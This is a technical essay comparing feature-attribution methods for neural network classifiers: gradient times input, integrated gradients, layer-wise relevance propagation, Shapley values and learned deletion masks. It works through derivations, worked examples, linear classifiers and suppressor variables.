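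Shrikumar and colleagues treated gradient times input mainly as a method to improve on. They proposed another method, DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. In one test, a network had to recognise 200-letter DNA sequences that contained two particular short patterns. In the sequence they show, DeepLIFT marked both patterns, while gradient times input missed one.

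The other route is layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues proposed in 2015. It starts with the score and passes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Each unit $j$ divides its share $R_j$ among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{a_j}\,R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight from $i$ to $j$. The fraction contains no derivative. Going back one more layer multiplies it by $a_j w_{jk}/a_k$, and the $a_j$ cancels. If the output's share is its activation, everything cancels except the first activation and the product of the weights, $a_i w_{ij} w_{jk}$.

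In a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero, that product of weights is the derivative along one route through the network. Summing over all routes gives the input times the gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues worked this out for the case where the denominator includes each unit's additive constant, and Ancona and colleagues proved it for networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. With other nonlinearities, the two methods can give different results.

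### What the derivation assumes

The mask argument assumes that deletion can be expressed as a mask, that the mask can take values between 0 and 1, and that the slope at $m = 1$ predicts the change in output when $m$ is set to 0.

Treating deletion as a mask means replacing the deleted part of the input with a baseline fixed in advance. Occlusion already requires this, so gradient times input is no worse in this respect.

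Intermediate values of $m$ are harder to justify, because a half-masked input is not a deletion. A photograph in which the dog has faded to half its brightness still shows a dog, and half of a word vector need not be the vector of any word. The derivative at $m = 1$ is even harder to justify, because it describes the effect of fading the dog by an infinitesimal amount. The objection to the gradient map was that nobody cares about making a pixel a thousandth brighter. This still partly applies to gradient times input, although it replaces arbitrary small changes with small steps towards deletion.

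The natural reply is that half-masks are only a means of computing the difference between two real cases, present and deleted. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) treats them this way. It starts with a mask that is either 0 or 1 at each pixel, then allows values in between because its optimisation needs gradients. I think the reply is right as far as it goes, but it means that we have to judge the estimate by how well it predicts actual deletions, and that depends on which intermediate inputs we use.

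Suppose we let the classifier receive $b_i + m_i^2(x_i - b_i)$ instead. A mask value of 1 still keeps the input and 0 still deletes it, so every deletion effect is unchanged. But the slope at $m = 1$ is now twice as large, and so is every estimate. Blurring gives a more realistic case. Fong and colleagues blur each pixel by an amount proportional to $1 - m$. On a grid of pixels, a blur much narrower than one pixel leaves the image practically untouched, so the slope at $m = 1$ is exactly zero and the first-order estimate would be zero everywhere, however much the score drops under the full blur. (Their program avoids this by mixing between a stack of increasingly blurred copies, which does have a slope.)

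Plain mixing of input and baseline is therefore a choice, and a reasonable one because it is the version that is exact for linear classifiers.

The remaining premise is that the slope at one end predicts the value at the other. This premise can be false, and we can write down the size of the error.

### The second-order correction

A first-order approximation ignores changes in the slope. The next term of the Taylor expansion takes account of them, at least as they appear from the starting point:

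$$D(R) \approx \sum_{i \in R} (x_i - b_i)\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \;-\; \frac12 \sum_{i,j \in R} (x_i - b_i)(x_j - b_j)\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}$$

The minus sign appears because deletion lowers the mask. If the slope with respect to the mask grows as $m$ rises, it is largest at $m = 1$, so the first sum overestimates the drop and the correction reduces that estimate.

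Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2 + 2x_1$ at the point (3, 1), with a baseline of zero. The score is 9. The derivatives are $x_2 + 2 = 3$ and $x_1 = 3$, so gradient times input gives 9 for $x_1$ and 3 for $x_2$. These values exactly match the drops in score from deleting each input alone. Setting $x_1$ to zero takes the score from 9 to 0, and setting $x_2$ to zero takes it from 9 to 6. The match is exact because the function is a straight line in each input when the other is held fixed.

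The estimated effect of deleting both inputs is 9 + 3 = 12, which is more than the whole score. The true effect is 9. The only nonzero second derivative is the mixed one, which equals 1 and appears twice in the double sum, once for each order of the two inputs. The correction is $-\tfrac12(3 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 3) = -3$, so the corrected estimate is 12 − 3 = 9.

Curvature in a single input produces a different error. For $x_1^2x_2$ at the same point, the score is again 9 and deleting $x_1$ removes all of it, but gradient times input gives $3 \times 6 = 18$. The second derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 2, so the correction is $-\tfrac12 \cdot 9 \cdot 2 = -9$, and the corrected estimate is 9.

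When three inputs interact, the second-order formula is not enough. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy classifier for study rooms, $3x_{\text{book}} + 2x_{\text{desk}}x_{\text{lamp}}x_{\text{book}}$, where each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it isn't. The score is 5 with all three objects present and 0 with none, so deleting everything lowers it by 5. Gradient times input gives 5 for the book and 2 each for the desk and the lamp, so it estimates a drop of 9. The second-order correction of −6 reduces the estimate to 3, and the third-order term of +2 brings it to 5.

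For a real network, deleting a region and measuring the change in the output is simpler than computing the correction. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so the full table of second derivatives has about 23 billion entries. Shortcuts avoid the full table when only one region is of interest, but each region then needs its own calculation. Deleting the region also takes just one run of the network, and the result has no remainder.

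The correction is more useful for understanding the error than for removing it. In an earlier paper, *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020), the same group (Deng, Zou and colleagues) tested how closely the second-order formula matches occlusion attributions in small networks trained on handwritten digits. They computed the attributions both directly and from the formula, then expressed the squared difference as a percentage of the attributions' squared size.

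| Deleted at once | Three-layer fully connected network | Three-layer convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0.05% | 13.17% |
| 2 × 2 pixels | 0.35% | 21.22% |
| 4 × 4 pixels | 2.00% | 35.93% |

Both networks used smooth nonlinearities. The first- and second-order terms account for almost everything in the simpler network, but they leave a good deal unexplained in the convolutional one, and more as the patch grows. Since the errors are squared, 36% corresponds to a discrepancy about 60% as large as the attributions. The second-order terms still help. On a measure of how badly attributions predict the effect of removing squares from the image, adding them lowered the average from 0.48 to 0.27 for this convolutional network, and from 0.84 to 0.75 for another with a different smooth nonlinearity.

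The formula doesn't help with ReLU networks. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, and so is the correction. The error comes from the bends between the linear pieces, which derivatives at the starting point don't capture. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the Taylor expansion doesn't strictly apply to these networks and suggest interpreting the results through softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU.

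### Averaging the slope along the path

There is also an exact expression, which works for ReLU networks as well. The total change in a function is the integral of its slope, so instead of taking the slope at the starting point, we can average it over the whole journey from present to deleted. For a single input,

$$D(i) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } b_i + \alpha(x_i - b_i)\big)\,d\alpha$$

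Ancona and colleagues state this for a baseline of zero. In this form, occlusion and gradient times input both multiply the distance to the baseline by a slope. Occlusion uses the average slope along the path from the input to the baseline, while gradient times input uses the slope at the input.

In the toy function, the slope with respect to $x_2$ is $2 - \cos x_2$. As $x_2$ decreases from 5 to 0, the slope rises from 1.716 to 3, then falls to 1. Its average over this range is 2.19, and multiplying this average by 5 gives the true deletion effect of 10.96.

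The same argument applies to a region $R$ when all the inputs in $R$ move together and everything outside $R$ stays fixed. The deletion effect of $R$ is then the sum, over the inputs in $R$, of distance times average slope. Each average slope depends on which other inputs are moving, which is why joint effects are not sums of individual effects.

If the region is the entire input, the formula becomes integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017:

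$$a_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b + \alpha(x - b)\big)\,d\alpha$$

The direction of the path doesn't affect an average along it, though people usually describe the path as running from the baseline to the input. Every point on the path is a mixture of the whole input and the whole baseline. If the input is a photograph and the baseline is black, the points are the same picture at different brightnesses.

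Integrated gradients satisfies completeness. At each point on the path, the rate at which the score changes with $\alpha$ is the sum over all inputs of distance times slope. Integrating that sum from 0 to 1 gives the total change in the score, so the attributions must add up to $f(x) - f(b)$. Gradient times input doesn't guarantee this, and in the example its attributions add up to 12 when the score is 9.

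All of these methods use the same derivative, $\partial g/\partial m_i$, but evaluate it at different mask values. For $x_1x_2 + 2x_1$ at (3, 1), the masked score is $3m_1m_2 + 6m_1$, so the derivatives are $3m_2 + 6$ with respect to $m_1$ and $3m_1$ with respect to $m_2$. Gradient times input evaluates both derivatives where both masks are 1. Single deletion averages each derivative as its own mask goes from 1 to 0 and the other stays at 1, which gives the same result as gradient times input in this example. Integrated gradients averages each derivative along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

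| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Single deletions | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Keeping only one input | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 7.5 | 1.5 | 9 |
| Shapley values | 7.5 | 1.5 | 9 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give attributions that add up to 9, but both get the effects of single deletions wrong. Removing $x_2$ lowers the score by 3, while its integrated gradients attribution is 1.5. The two methods divide the score among the inputs, so neither should be thought of as a corrected version of gradient times input.

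The attribution depends heavily on where along the path one takes the slope. Fong's thesis reproduces a chart by Sturmfels and colleagues that shows a network's output for "goldfinch" as a picture of the bird brightens from black. The output levels off at about a tenth of full brightness, and the gradient is small from there on. Gradient times input uses the slope at full brightness, where the curve is flat. Integrated gradients includes the steep part, but it requires computing the gradient at many points. The number of points doesn't grow with the number of pixels, so the method still takes much less computation than occluding every pixel.

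### Which terms each measure keeps

Deng and colleagues compared attribution methods by expanding the score into Taylor terms and checking which terms each method assigns to a given input. Some terms involve only one input, and others are interactions among several. Their papers seem to contradict each other about occlusion. In 2020 they wrote that deleting a single feature leaves out the interactions, but in 2023 they wrote that it counts every interaction in full once for each feature involved.

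Both statements are correct, because the earlier paper expands around the input and the later one around the baseline. Around the input (3, 1), the running example is

$$f = 9 + 3\Delta_1 + 3\Delta_2 + \Delta_1\Delta_2$$

where $\Delta$ is the change from the original values, so deleting an input means $\Delta_1 = -3$ or $\Delta_2 = -1$. (With this convention the terms give the change in the score, which is the deletion effect with its sign reversed.) When only $x_1$ goes, $\Delta_2$ is zero and the interaction disappears. Gradient times input keeps only the first-order term of each feature. Deleting one feature keeps that term and all the higher powers of the same $\Delta$. Deleting a patch keeps everything that involves only features inside the patch, including their interactions. This is the natural expansion for someone who wants to know the error of gradient times input, because the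 error consists of exactly the terms that deletion keeps and gradient times input drops.

Expanded around the baseline, the same function is $2x_1 + x_1x_2$, which at (3, 1) equals 6 + 3 = 9. The 3 comes from the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$. Deleting $x_1$ removes both terms, and deleting $x_2$ removes only the interaction, so the effects of the two single deletions count the 3 twice and add up to 12 instead of 9.

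The 2023 paper also equates gradient times input with the first-order term of a single feature, which is wrong for an expansion around the baseline because the first-order terms there use slopes at the baseline, which give 6 and 0 instead of 9 and 3. Differentiating a term such as $(x_1 - b_1)^2(x_2 - b_2)$ with respect to $x_1$ and then multiplying by $x_1 - b_1$ gives the same term multiplied by 2, the exponent of $x_1 - b_1$. Gradient times input therefore credits each input with every term it appears in, multiplied by the input's exponent in that term. Together with the results of Deng and colleagues for the other methods, this gives a complete comparison. Consider a term in which $x_i$ has exponent $k_i \geq 1$, the exponents add up to $K$, and $s$ different inputs appear.

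| Method | Share of the term that goes to $x_i$ |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | $k_i$ |
| Single deletion | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | $k_i / K$ |
| Shapley value | $1 / s$ |

The single term $x_1^2x_2$ equals 9 at (3, 1). Gradient times input attributes 18 to $x_1$ and 9 to $x_2$, while deleting each input in turn by setting it to zero attributes 9 to each. With zero as the baseline, integrated gradients gives 6 and 3, and Shapley values give 4.5 each. In *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) work through a longer polynomial and find the same two-thirds and one-third split for integrated gradients.

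The table shows that gradient times input is guaranteed to match single deletions if no input ever has an exponent above 1, however many interactions there are. Interactions cause errors only in the estimates for larger regions. Exponents above 1 cause errors in the estimates for single inputs, and these errors can be large when the exponent is high. For example, the estimate for a tenth-power term is ten times too large.

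Deng and colleagues rank the methods by whether they assign every term completely and only once, and both gradient times input and occlusion do poorly by that standard. The standard is reasonable for dividing up a score, but not for predicting the effect of deleting an input.

### Learned masks

If a slope is reliable only near the point where someone measured it, an obvious remedy is to take a small step, measure again and continue. Fong and Vedaldi do this with the mask itself. They look for a mask that deletes as little as possible while lowering the class output as much as possible, which means minimising

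$$\lambda \sum_i (1 - m_i) + g(m)$$

where $\lambda$ sets a price on each unit of deletion. The standard tool is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the mask a little in the direction that lowers this sum fastest. At $m = 1$, the derivative with respect to $m_i$ is $(x_i - b_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i - \lambda$. So from an intact image, with plain mixing, the first step starts to delete exactly those parts whose gradient times input exceeds the price. The next step uses the slopes of the slightly faded image, and so on. If two dogs are in the picture and one has nearly gone, the slopes for the other can grow, and later steps can respond to that.

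The actual procedure deletes by blurring and starts from a circular mask in the centre of the image, the smallest that achieves 99% of the drop caused by blurring everything. It then takes 300 gradient steps. A gradient typically takes two or three times as much computation as an ordinary run, so this is equivalent to some 600 to 900 runs, about as many as the 784 masks of their occlusion maps.

A search this flexible can also find masks that change the network's output without deleting the object. In one example, the mask drew swirls along the rim of a cup, and the network stopped recognising the picture though the cup was still plainly visible. In another, the mask put sharp-edged marks in the sky instead of deleting a pole. Fong and Vedaldi responded by learning the mask on a coarse 28 by 28 grid, penalising abrupt changes in it, and shifting the image by a few random pixels at each step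 so that the mask couldn't depend on exact alignment. Gradient times input doesn't search for a mask, so it can't produce such patterns, but its gradients come from the same network with the same sensitivities.

The advantage of a learned mask is that anyone can check it by applying it. In a picture of a truck, blurring a box chosen from the learned mask greatly lowered the class probability. Blurring a box on the rear bumper, which another attribution method had highlighted, raised that probability from 0.717 to 0.850.

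A weakness of the formula is that its masks depend on $\lambda$, with no clear way to compare the masks that different settings produce. The penalties for deletion and roughness are in different units from the class output. In 2019, Fong and colleagues removed the trade-off between these terms by fixing the fraction of the image to keep and searching for the smooth mask of that area that gives the highest score. An extra term compares the sorted mask values with a list of zeros followed by the right number of ones, which fixes the area and also pushes the mask away from half-deleted values. The search starts at $m = 1$ and takes 1,600 steps for each area, so one photograph needs 9,600 gradients for six areas from 5% to 80%.

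They call a mask extremal if it is the smallest that still reaches a chosen score, such as the score of the intact image. For a picture of a porcupine, the best 15% of the image scored higher than the whole picture. This can happen only if the mask removed evidence against "porcupine" or the blur added evidence for it.

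## What the method gives for linear classifiers

Second-order terms, path averages and learned masks all deal with slopes that change between the input and the baseline. In a linear classifier, with score $f(x) = w \cdot x + c$, the slopes are constant, so the first-order estimate has no error. Any remaining doubt about gradient times input in this case is about whether deletion effects are a good measure of attribution.

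### One gradient map for every image

The gradient map of a linear classifier is its list of weights $w$, whatever the input, which is why Fong and Vedaldi objected to it. A robin classifier would have the same map for a robin and for an empty street. With a baseline of zero, gradient times input is $w \odot x$, the list of products $w_i x_i$, so a pixel gets a large attribution only if its weight and value are both sizeable.

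In the four-pixel classifier from the Stanford slides, the weights for "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, and the pixel values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The third pixel has the largest weight, but the products of weight and value are 84, 300.3, 50.4 and 0, so it added less to the score than either of the first two. The second pixel supplied 69% of the products' total. For a black image, every product would be zero, but the gradient map would still be 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0.

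A defender of the gradient can reply that it answers another question. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

The derivatives, 1.05 and 10, show that the next dollar is better put into the second investment, which returns almost ten times as much per dollar. If the person has put 100,000 dollars into the first investment and 1,000 into the second, the model predicts 115,000 dollars, with 105,000 from the first and 10,000 from the second. (The paper gives the second contribution as 1,000, which is a slip because the two must add up to 115,000.) The first investment therefore contributes over ten times as much as the second, despite its smaller derivative.

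Ancona and colleagues call the derivatives a local attribution and the products a global one. They give adversarial perturbations as an example of where local attributions are useful. These are tiny changes to an image that make a network misclassify it. An attacker looks for the pixels with the steepest slopes, regardless of how much those pixels currently contribute.

The reply is a good defence of the gradient, but not as an attribution. The numbers 1.05 and 10 don't show how much each of the two investments contributed to the 115,000 dollars. The unchanging map is fine as a general description of the classifier, because a linear classifier treats each pixel the same way in every image.

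### Every deletion effect is a sum

For a linear score, the estimate $\hat D(R)$ equals the true deletion effect for every region $R$. To see this, write out the score before and after deletion:

$$D(R) = \Big(\sum_{i} w_i x_i + c\Big) - \Big(\sum_{i \notin R} w_i x_i + \sum_{i \in R} w_i b_i + c\Big) = \sum_{i \in R} w_i (x_i - b_i)$$

The terms outside $R$ appear in both scores and cancel. With a baseline of zero, the deletion effect is the sum of $w_i x_i$ over $R$. A different baseline gives a different effect for the same classifier. The proof holds for regions of any size or shape.

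Here is an example with four inputs and a baseline of zero.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight $w_i$ | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Value $x_i$ | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Attribution $w_i x_i$ | 2 | −4 | 0 | 1.5 |

If $c = 0$, the score is −0.5. Deleting input 2 raises it to 3.5, a deletion effect of −4. Deleting inputs 1 and 2 together leaves only the 1.5 from input 4, so the deletion effect is −0.5 − 1.5 = −2, the sum of the separate effects, 2 and −4. The effect of deleting any of the 15 non-empty subsets of the inputs can be calculated from the four products in the same way.

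Input 4 has the largest weight but a smaller attribution than input 1. Input 3 gets zero attribution, whatever its weight, because its value equals the baseline.

Redundant and joint evidence can't occur in a linear classifier, because how much each input adds to the score doesn't depend on the other inputs. Keeping only input 1 raises the score from 0 to 2, and deleting only input 1 lowers it by 2. In a picture with two dogs, covering one removes its full contribution, even though the other is still visible.

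### The constant and the rival class

Deleting an input doesn't change the constant $c$, so $c$ cancels in the proof and isn't attributed to any input. With a baseline of zero, $c$ is the score when all inputs are deleted, so the attributions add up to $f(x) - c$.

This can mislead a reader of the map. Suppose $c = 1$ in the example and the classifier answers "yes" whenever the score is positive. The attributions still add up to −0.5, so the inputs taken together are evidence for "no", but the constant raises the score to 0.5 and the answer is "yes". A map of the four products therefore looks like an explanation of the opposite answer unless the baseline score is shown next to it.

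When there are several classes, the classifier picks the one with the highest score, so evidence for "dog" matters only in comparison with the evidence for the other classes. The difference between two linear scores is itself linear:

$$f_{\text{dog}} - f_{\text{cat}} = (w_{\text{dog}} - w_{\text{cat}}) \cdot x + (c_{\text{dog}} - c_{\text{cat}})$$

Everything above therefore applies to the margin between two classes, with the difference between their weights in place of $w$. On the Stanford slide, the cat class has weights 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2, and a constant of 1.1.

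| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution of the dog's score | 84 | 300.3 | 50.4 | 0 |
| Attribution of the margin over the cat | 72.8 | 415.8 | 48 | −4 |

The second row's entries and the difference of the constants, 2.1, add up to the margin of 534.7. The fourth pixel has no effect on the dog's score, but it counts against "dog" in the comparison because it raises the cat's score. The second pixel's attribution is larger in the comparison than for the dog's score alone, because the pixel also lowers the cat's score.

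The margin also avoids the arbitrariness that Srinivas and Fleuret found in single scores. Subtracting 1.5 from the first pixel's weight in all three classes lowers all three scores by the same amount on any image, so no probability changes. But the first pixel's attribution for the dog score drops from 84 to 0, while its attribution for the margin stays at 72.8. For a linear classifier, there is little reason not to use the margin to explain why the answer was "dog" and not "cat".

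### When all the methods agree

Ancona and colleagues introduced a property called Sensitivity-$n$ to describe how well attributions account for the deletion of several inputs at once. An attribution method satisfies it if, for every set $R$ of exactly $n$ inputs, the attributions add up to the deletion effect:

$$\sum_{i \in R} a_i = D(R) \quad \text{for all } R \text{ with } |R| = n$$

Deleting inputs one at a time satisfies Sensitivity-1 by definition. When $n$ is the total number of inputs, Sensitivity-$n$ is completeness, which integrated gradients satisfies. For the function $x_1x_2 + 2x_1$ at (3, 1), single deletions give attributions of 9 and 3. These violate Sensitivity-2 because they sum to 12, while deleting both inputs changes the output by 9. Integrated gradients satisfies Sensitivity-2 for this function but not Sensitivity-1.

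The paper compares five methods: gradient times input, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT and single deletions. According to its Proposition 4, all five satisfy Sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$ if and only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task, in which case they give the same attributions.

The "if" part is easy to check with a baseline of zero. Gradient times input gives $w_i x_i$. Integrated gradients gives the same result because the slope it averages is $w_i$ everywhere on the path. Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT differ from gradient times input only in the slope they use at each nonlinearity, and a linear model has no nonlinearities, so they also give $w_i x_i$. Single deletions give $w_i x_i$ by the subtraction above.

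The proof of the "only if" part assumes that any non-linear model has two inputs whose joint deletion effect differs from the sum of their single effects, but the function $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ has no such pair. At (3, 1), for example, the single deletion effects are 9 and 1, and the joint effect is 10. Single deletions therefore satisfy Sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$, although the function is non-linear. More generally, one number per input is enough to predict the effect of every deletion whenever the score is a sum of separate functions of the inputs.

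Agreement among the five methods requires more. For $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, gradient times input gives 18 and 2, so this example doesn't contradict the proposition, although it does invalidate the proof. Strictly speaking, the proposition fails for $|x_1| + |x_2|$. All five methods agree on every deletion for this function, because the output changes linearly as each input goes to zero and the bend lies exactly at the baseline. A trained image network is unlikely to have either form, but models that add up one curve per column of a table are common. For these models, single deletions are exact for every group of columns, while gradient times input is not.

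Shapley values also agree for linear scores, because they average the change in score from restoring part $i$, and this change is $w_i(x_i - b_i)$ whichever parts are already present. One variant replaces absent inputs with random values from the data, independently of the inputs that are present. For this variant, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the Shapley values of a linear model as $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the average of input $i$. This is gradient times input with the average as the baseline.

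*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that the agreement extends to any method that shares three properties of Shapley values: completeness, an attribution of zero for an input that never affects the score, and the rule for weighted sums, applied here to models instead of games.

If a score depends on only one input, $x_j$, the other inputs get zero attribution, so by completeness $x_j$ gets all of $f(x) - f(b)$. A linear score is a sum of such one-input scores and a constant, and by the rule for weighted sums, we can add their attributions. Each input $x_i$ must therefore get $w_i(x_i - b_i)$. For smooth non-linear scores, the same three properties give gradient times input plus a remainder, which Taimeskhanov and Garreau bound in terms of the score's largest curvature.

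The agreement is weaker evidence for these methods than it may seem. If three common properties are enough to determine the answer, a linear model can reveal a gross error in a method but can't help in choosing among methods without one.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau themselves conclude that the properties are too restrictive, and they keep only the rule for weighted sums. In their introductory example of an alternative, with two inputs between 0 and 1, the attribution of one input is the score averaged over all values of the other. For the score $2x_1$, this gives $x_2$ an attribution of 1, although $x_2$ has no effect on the score. That seems a serious drawback of the less restrictive approach, at least for anyone who wants to know which parts of an input the classifier relied on.

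### Exact for scores, not for probabilities

A linear classifier's probabilities are not linear. With two classes, softmax reduces to the sigmoid function of the margin $s$ between their scores:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Suppose two inputs each contribute 3 to the margin and $c = 0$. The margin is 6 and the probability is 0.9975. Deleting one input lowers the margin to 3 and the probability to 0.9526, a drop of 0.045. The sigmoid's slope at 6 is $p(1-p) = 0.0025$, and multiplying it by the contribution of 3 gives an estimate of 0.007, about one sixth of the true drop.

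The choice of method made no difference for the margin, but now it makes a large difference. Each number in the table is the attribution of each of the two inputs, which is the same for both, with a baseline of zero.

| | Margin | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3 | 0.007 |
| Single deletion | 3 | 0.045 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 0.249 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 0.249 |
| Keeping only that input | 3 | 0.453 |

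The two inputs together raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.9975, and only integrated gradients and Shapley values divide that increase exactly.

Gradient times input can also overestimate the effect of deleting an input. If the contributions are 3 and −3, the margin is 0, the probability is 0.5 and the slope is at its maximum of 0.25. The estimated drop from deleting the input that contributes 3 is 0.75, which is more than the original probability of 0.5. The true drop is 0.453.

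Attributing the probability instead of the margin does not change the order of the inputs. Gradient times input for the probability is $w_i x_i$ multiplied by $p(1-p)$, which is the same for every input, so a map scaled to its own brightest pixel looks the same for both outputs. Deleting inputs one at a time also gives the same order, because removing a larger contribution always lowers the probability more. Either output therefore works for ranking the inputs of a two-class linear model, but the margin is the one to use for measuring how much an input mattered or for adding up the effects of several inputs.

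### An input that contains only noise

An exact deletion effect can still invite a wrong conclusion. Suppose the first input is a signal plus noise, and the second is the same noise alone:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

The signal $z$ is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The weights $w = (1, -1)$ give the score $x_1 - x_2 = z$, which always matches the class. Statisticians call an input like $x_2$ a suppressor variable. It has no statistical association with the class, but it improves the prediction because the model can use it to subtract noise from another input. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyzes this example, which goes back to 2014 work by Stefan Haufe's group.

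To keep the numbers simple, let the noise also be 1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the signal.

| Signal | Noise | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |

Whenever signal and noise have opposite signs, the noise input receives the entire attribution and the input that contains the signal receives none. The value $x_2 = -1$ occurs equally often in both classes, so it isn't evidence for the first class, although a reader of the second line might conclude that it is.

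Wilming and colleagues work out a more general version, in which the noise in the two inputs has correlation $\rho$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$. The weights of the best linear classifier are then in the proportion

$$w_1 : w_2 = 1 : -\rho\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

They derive formulas for a range of attribution methods. The gradient, integrated gradients, the usual form of Shapley values and several others all give the suppressor a non-zero attribution when $\rho$ is not zero. Their formula for integrated gradients contains squared inputs, which can't be right for a linear score. The correct value is $w_i(x_i - b_i)$, and their conclusion still holds unless $x_2$ equals its baseline. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already found the problem experimentally, in a benchmark of many popular methods on simulated linear data.

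Wilming and colleagues also point out that the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative input. This ratio depends on the units. If we record $x_2$ in units ten times larger, its values and $s_2$ become ten times smaller and its weight becomes ten times larger. Multiplying the weight by the input removes this dependence. The typical (root-mean-square) size of $w_2x_2$ is proportional to $|\rho|\,s_1$, and that of $w_1x_1$ to $\sqrt{1 + s_1^2}$, which is always larger. Gradient times input is therefore less misleading about suppressors than the gradient map, but it still gives them nonzero attributions.

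Suppressors can occur in practice as well as in toy examples. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model corrects the measured pressure for the patient's age. An elderly patient's age then gets a large negative attribution, although age alone doesn't help predict the disease. Lighting can be a suppressor in photographs. *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health*, a brain-imaging study, describes one brain connection whose measured strength mixes a mental ability with head motion, and another that reflects only the motion and can therefore be used to correct the first.

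The practical danger is that people misread the map. Haufe and colleagues note that a hiring model with a non-zero weight on a protected attribute such as sex may be exploiting that attribute or removing its influence from other inputs. *Feature salience* (2026) makes the same point about watermarks in images. If a watermark appears mostly with one class, the model can use it as a shortcut, and then fails when the watermark disappears. It is much less worrying if the model uses the watermark only to subtract a disturbance. In the toy example, if the noise disappears from both inputs, then $x_1 = z$ and $x_2 = 0$, and the score is still right. A high attribution can arise in either case, so it is only a reason to investigate further.

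### Does the model use the noise?

One reply is that the model does use $x_2$. If we set $x_2$ to zero, the score becomes $x_1$, which is 0 in half of all cases. Predictions in those cases are no better than chance, so accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. The noise input is useless by itself but improves accuracy in combination with $x_1$, and $w \odot x$ correctly shows that the score depends on it.

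Giving credit to $x_2$ is defensible as a statement about evidence. When $x_1$ is 0, the two classes are equally likely given $x_1$ alone, and the value of $x_2$ determines which one it is. *cc-Shapley* (2026) explains this in causal terms. $x_1$ is a collider, a common effect of two independent causes, here the class and the noise. Once the common effect is known, each cause becomes informative about the other.

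Chen and colleagues describe a choice between attributions that are true to the model and attributions that are true to the data. The first kind is $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. The second is a Shapley value that fills in absent inputs only with values that fit the inputs still present. They tested both on a model of loan defaults whose log-odds are linear in the inputs. For each applicant, they replaced as many as ten inputs with their averages, in the order of the attributions. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the first kind's order. This was almost inevitable, because $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ is exactly how much a linear score falls when input $i$ is set to its average.

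For a question about the data, one study used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. Ranking the genes by attributions that respect correlations in the data recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by attributions that ignore correlations. The same method has a drawback when the question is about the model. In a linear model of mortality trained without body mass index, it still gave body mass index some importance, because that measure is correlated with inputs the model did have.

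Being true to the data in this sense does not remove the suppressor problem either. When $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = -1$, the expected score is 0 if neither input or only one is known, and 1 if both are known. By symmetry, each input gets a Shapley value of one half, so the noise still receives half the credit. Wilming and colleagues also find a non-zero value for this variant in their general example.

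Haufe and colleagues have a better answer to the reply, which is to ask what "using" an input means. If the noise in the world increases, $x_1$ and $x_2$ increase together and the model's output stays the same. Across the data, the output is statistically independent of $x_2$. A mask changes $x_2$ and holds $x_1$ fixed, which can produce combinations such as (2, 0) that never occur in the data. So the model uses $x_2$ in the sense that changing this number alone changes the output, but not in the sense that the output responds to the noise that $x_2$ measures.

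The objection therefore doesn't affect the use of $w \odot x$ to measure deletion effects, but it does rule out reading a positive attribution as a sign that the part is associated with the class. Haufe and colleagues propose that, for many uses of attribution, a method must not give positive attributions to parts that have no association with the class. They are surely right when the goal is to find disease genes or decide which symptom to treat. The condition is less useful for testing whether a method describes the model, because a method that assigns zero to every input would pass.

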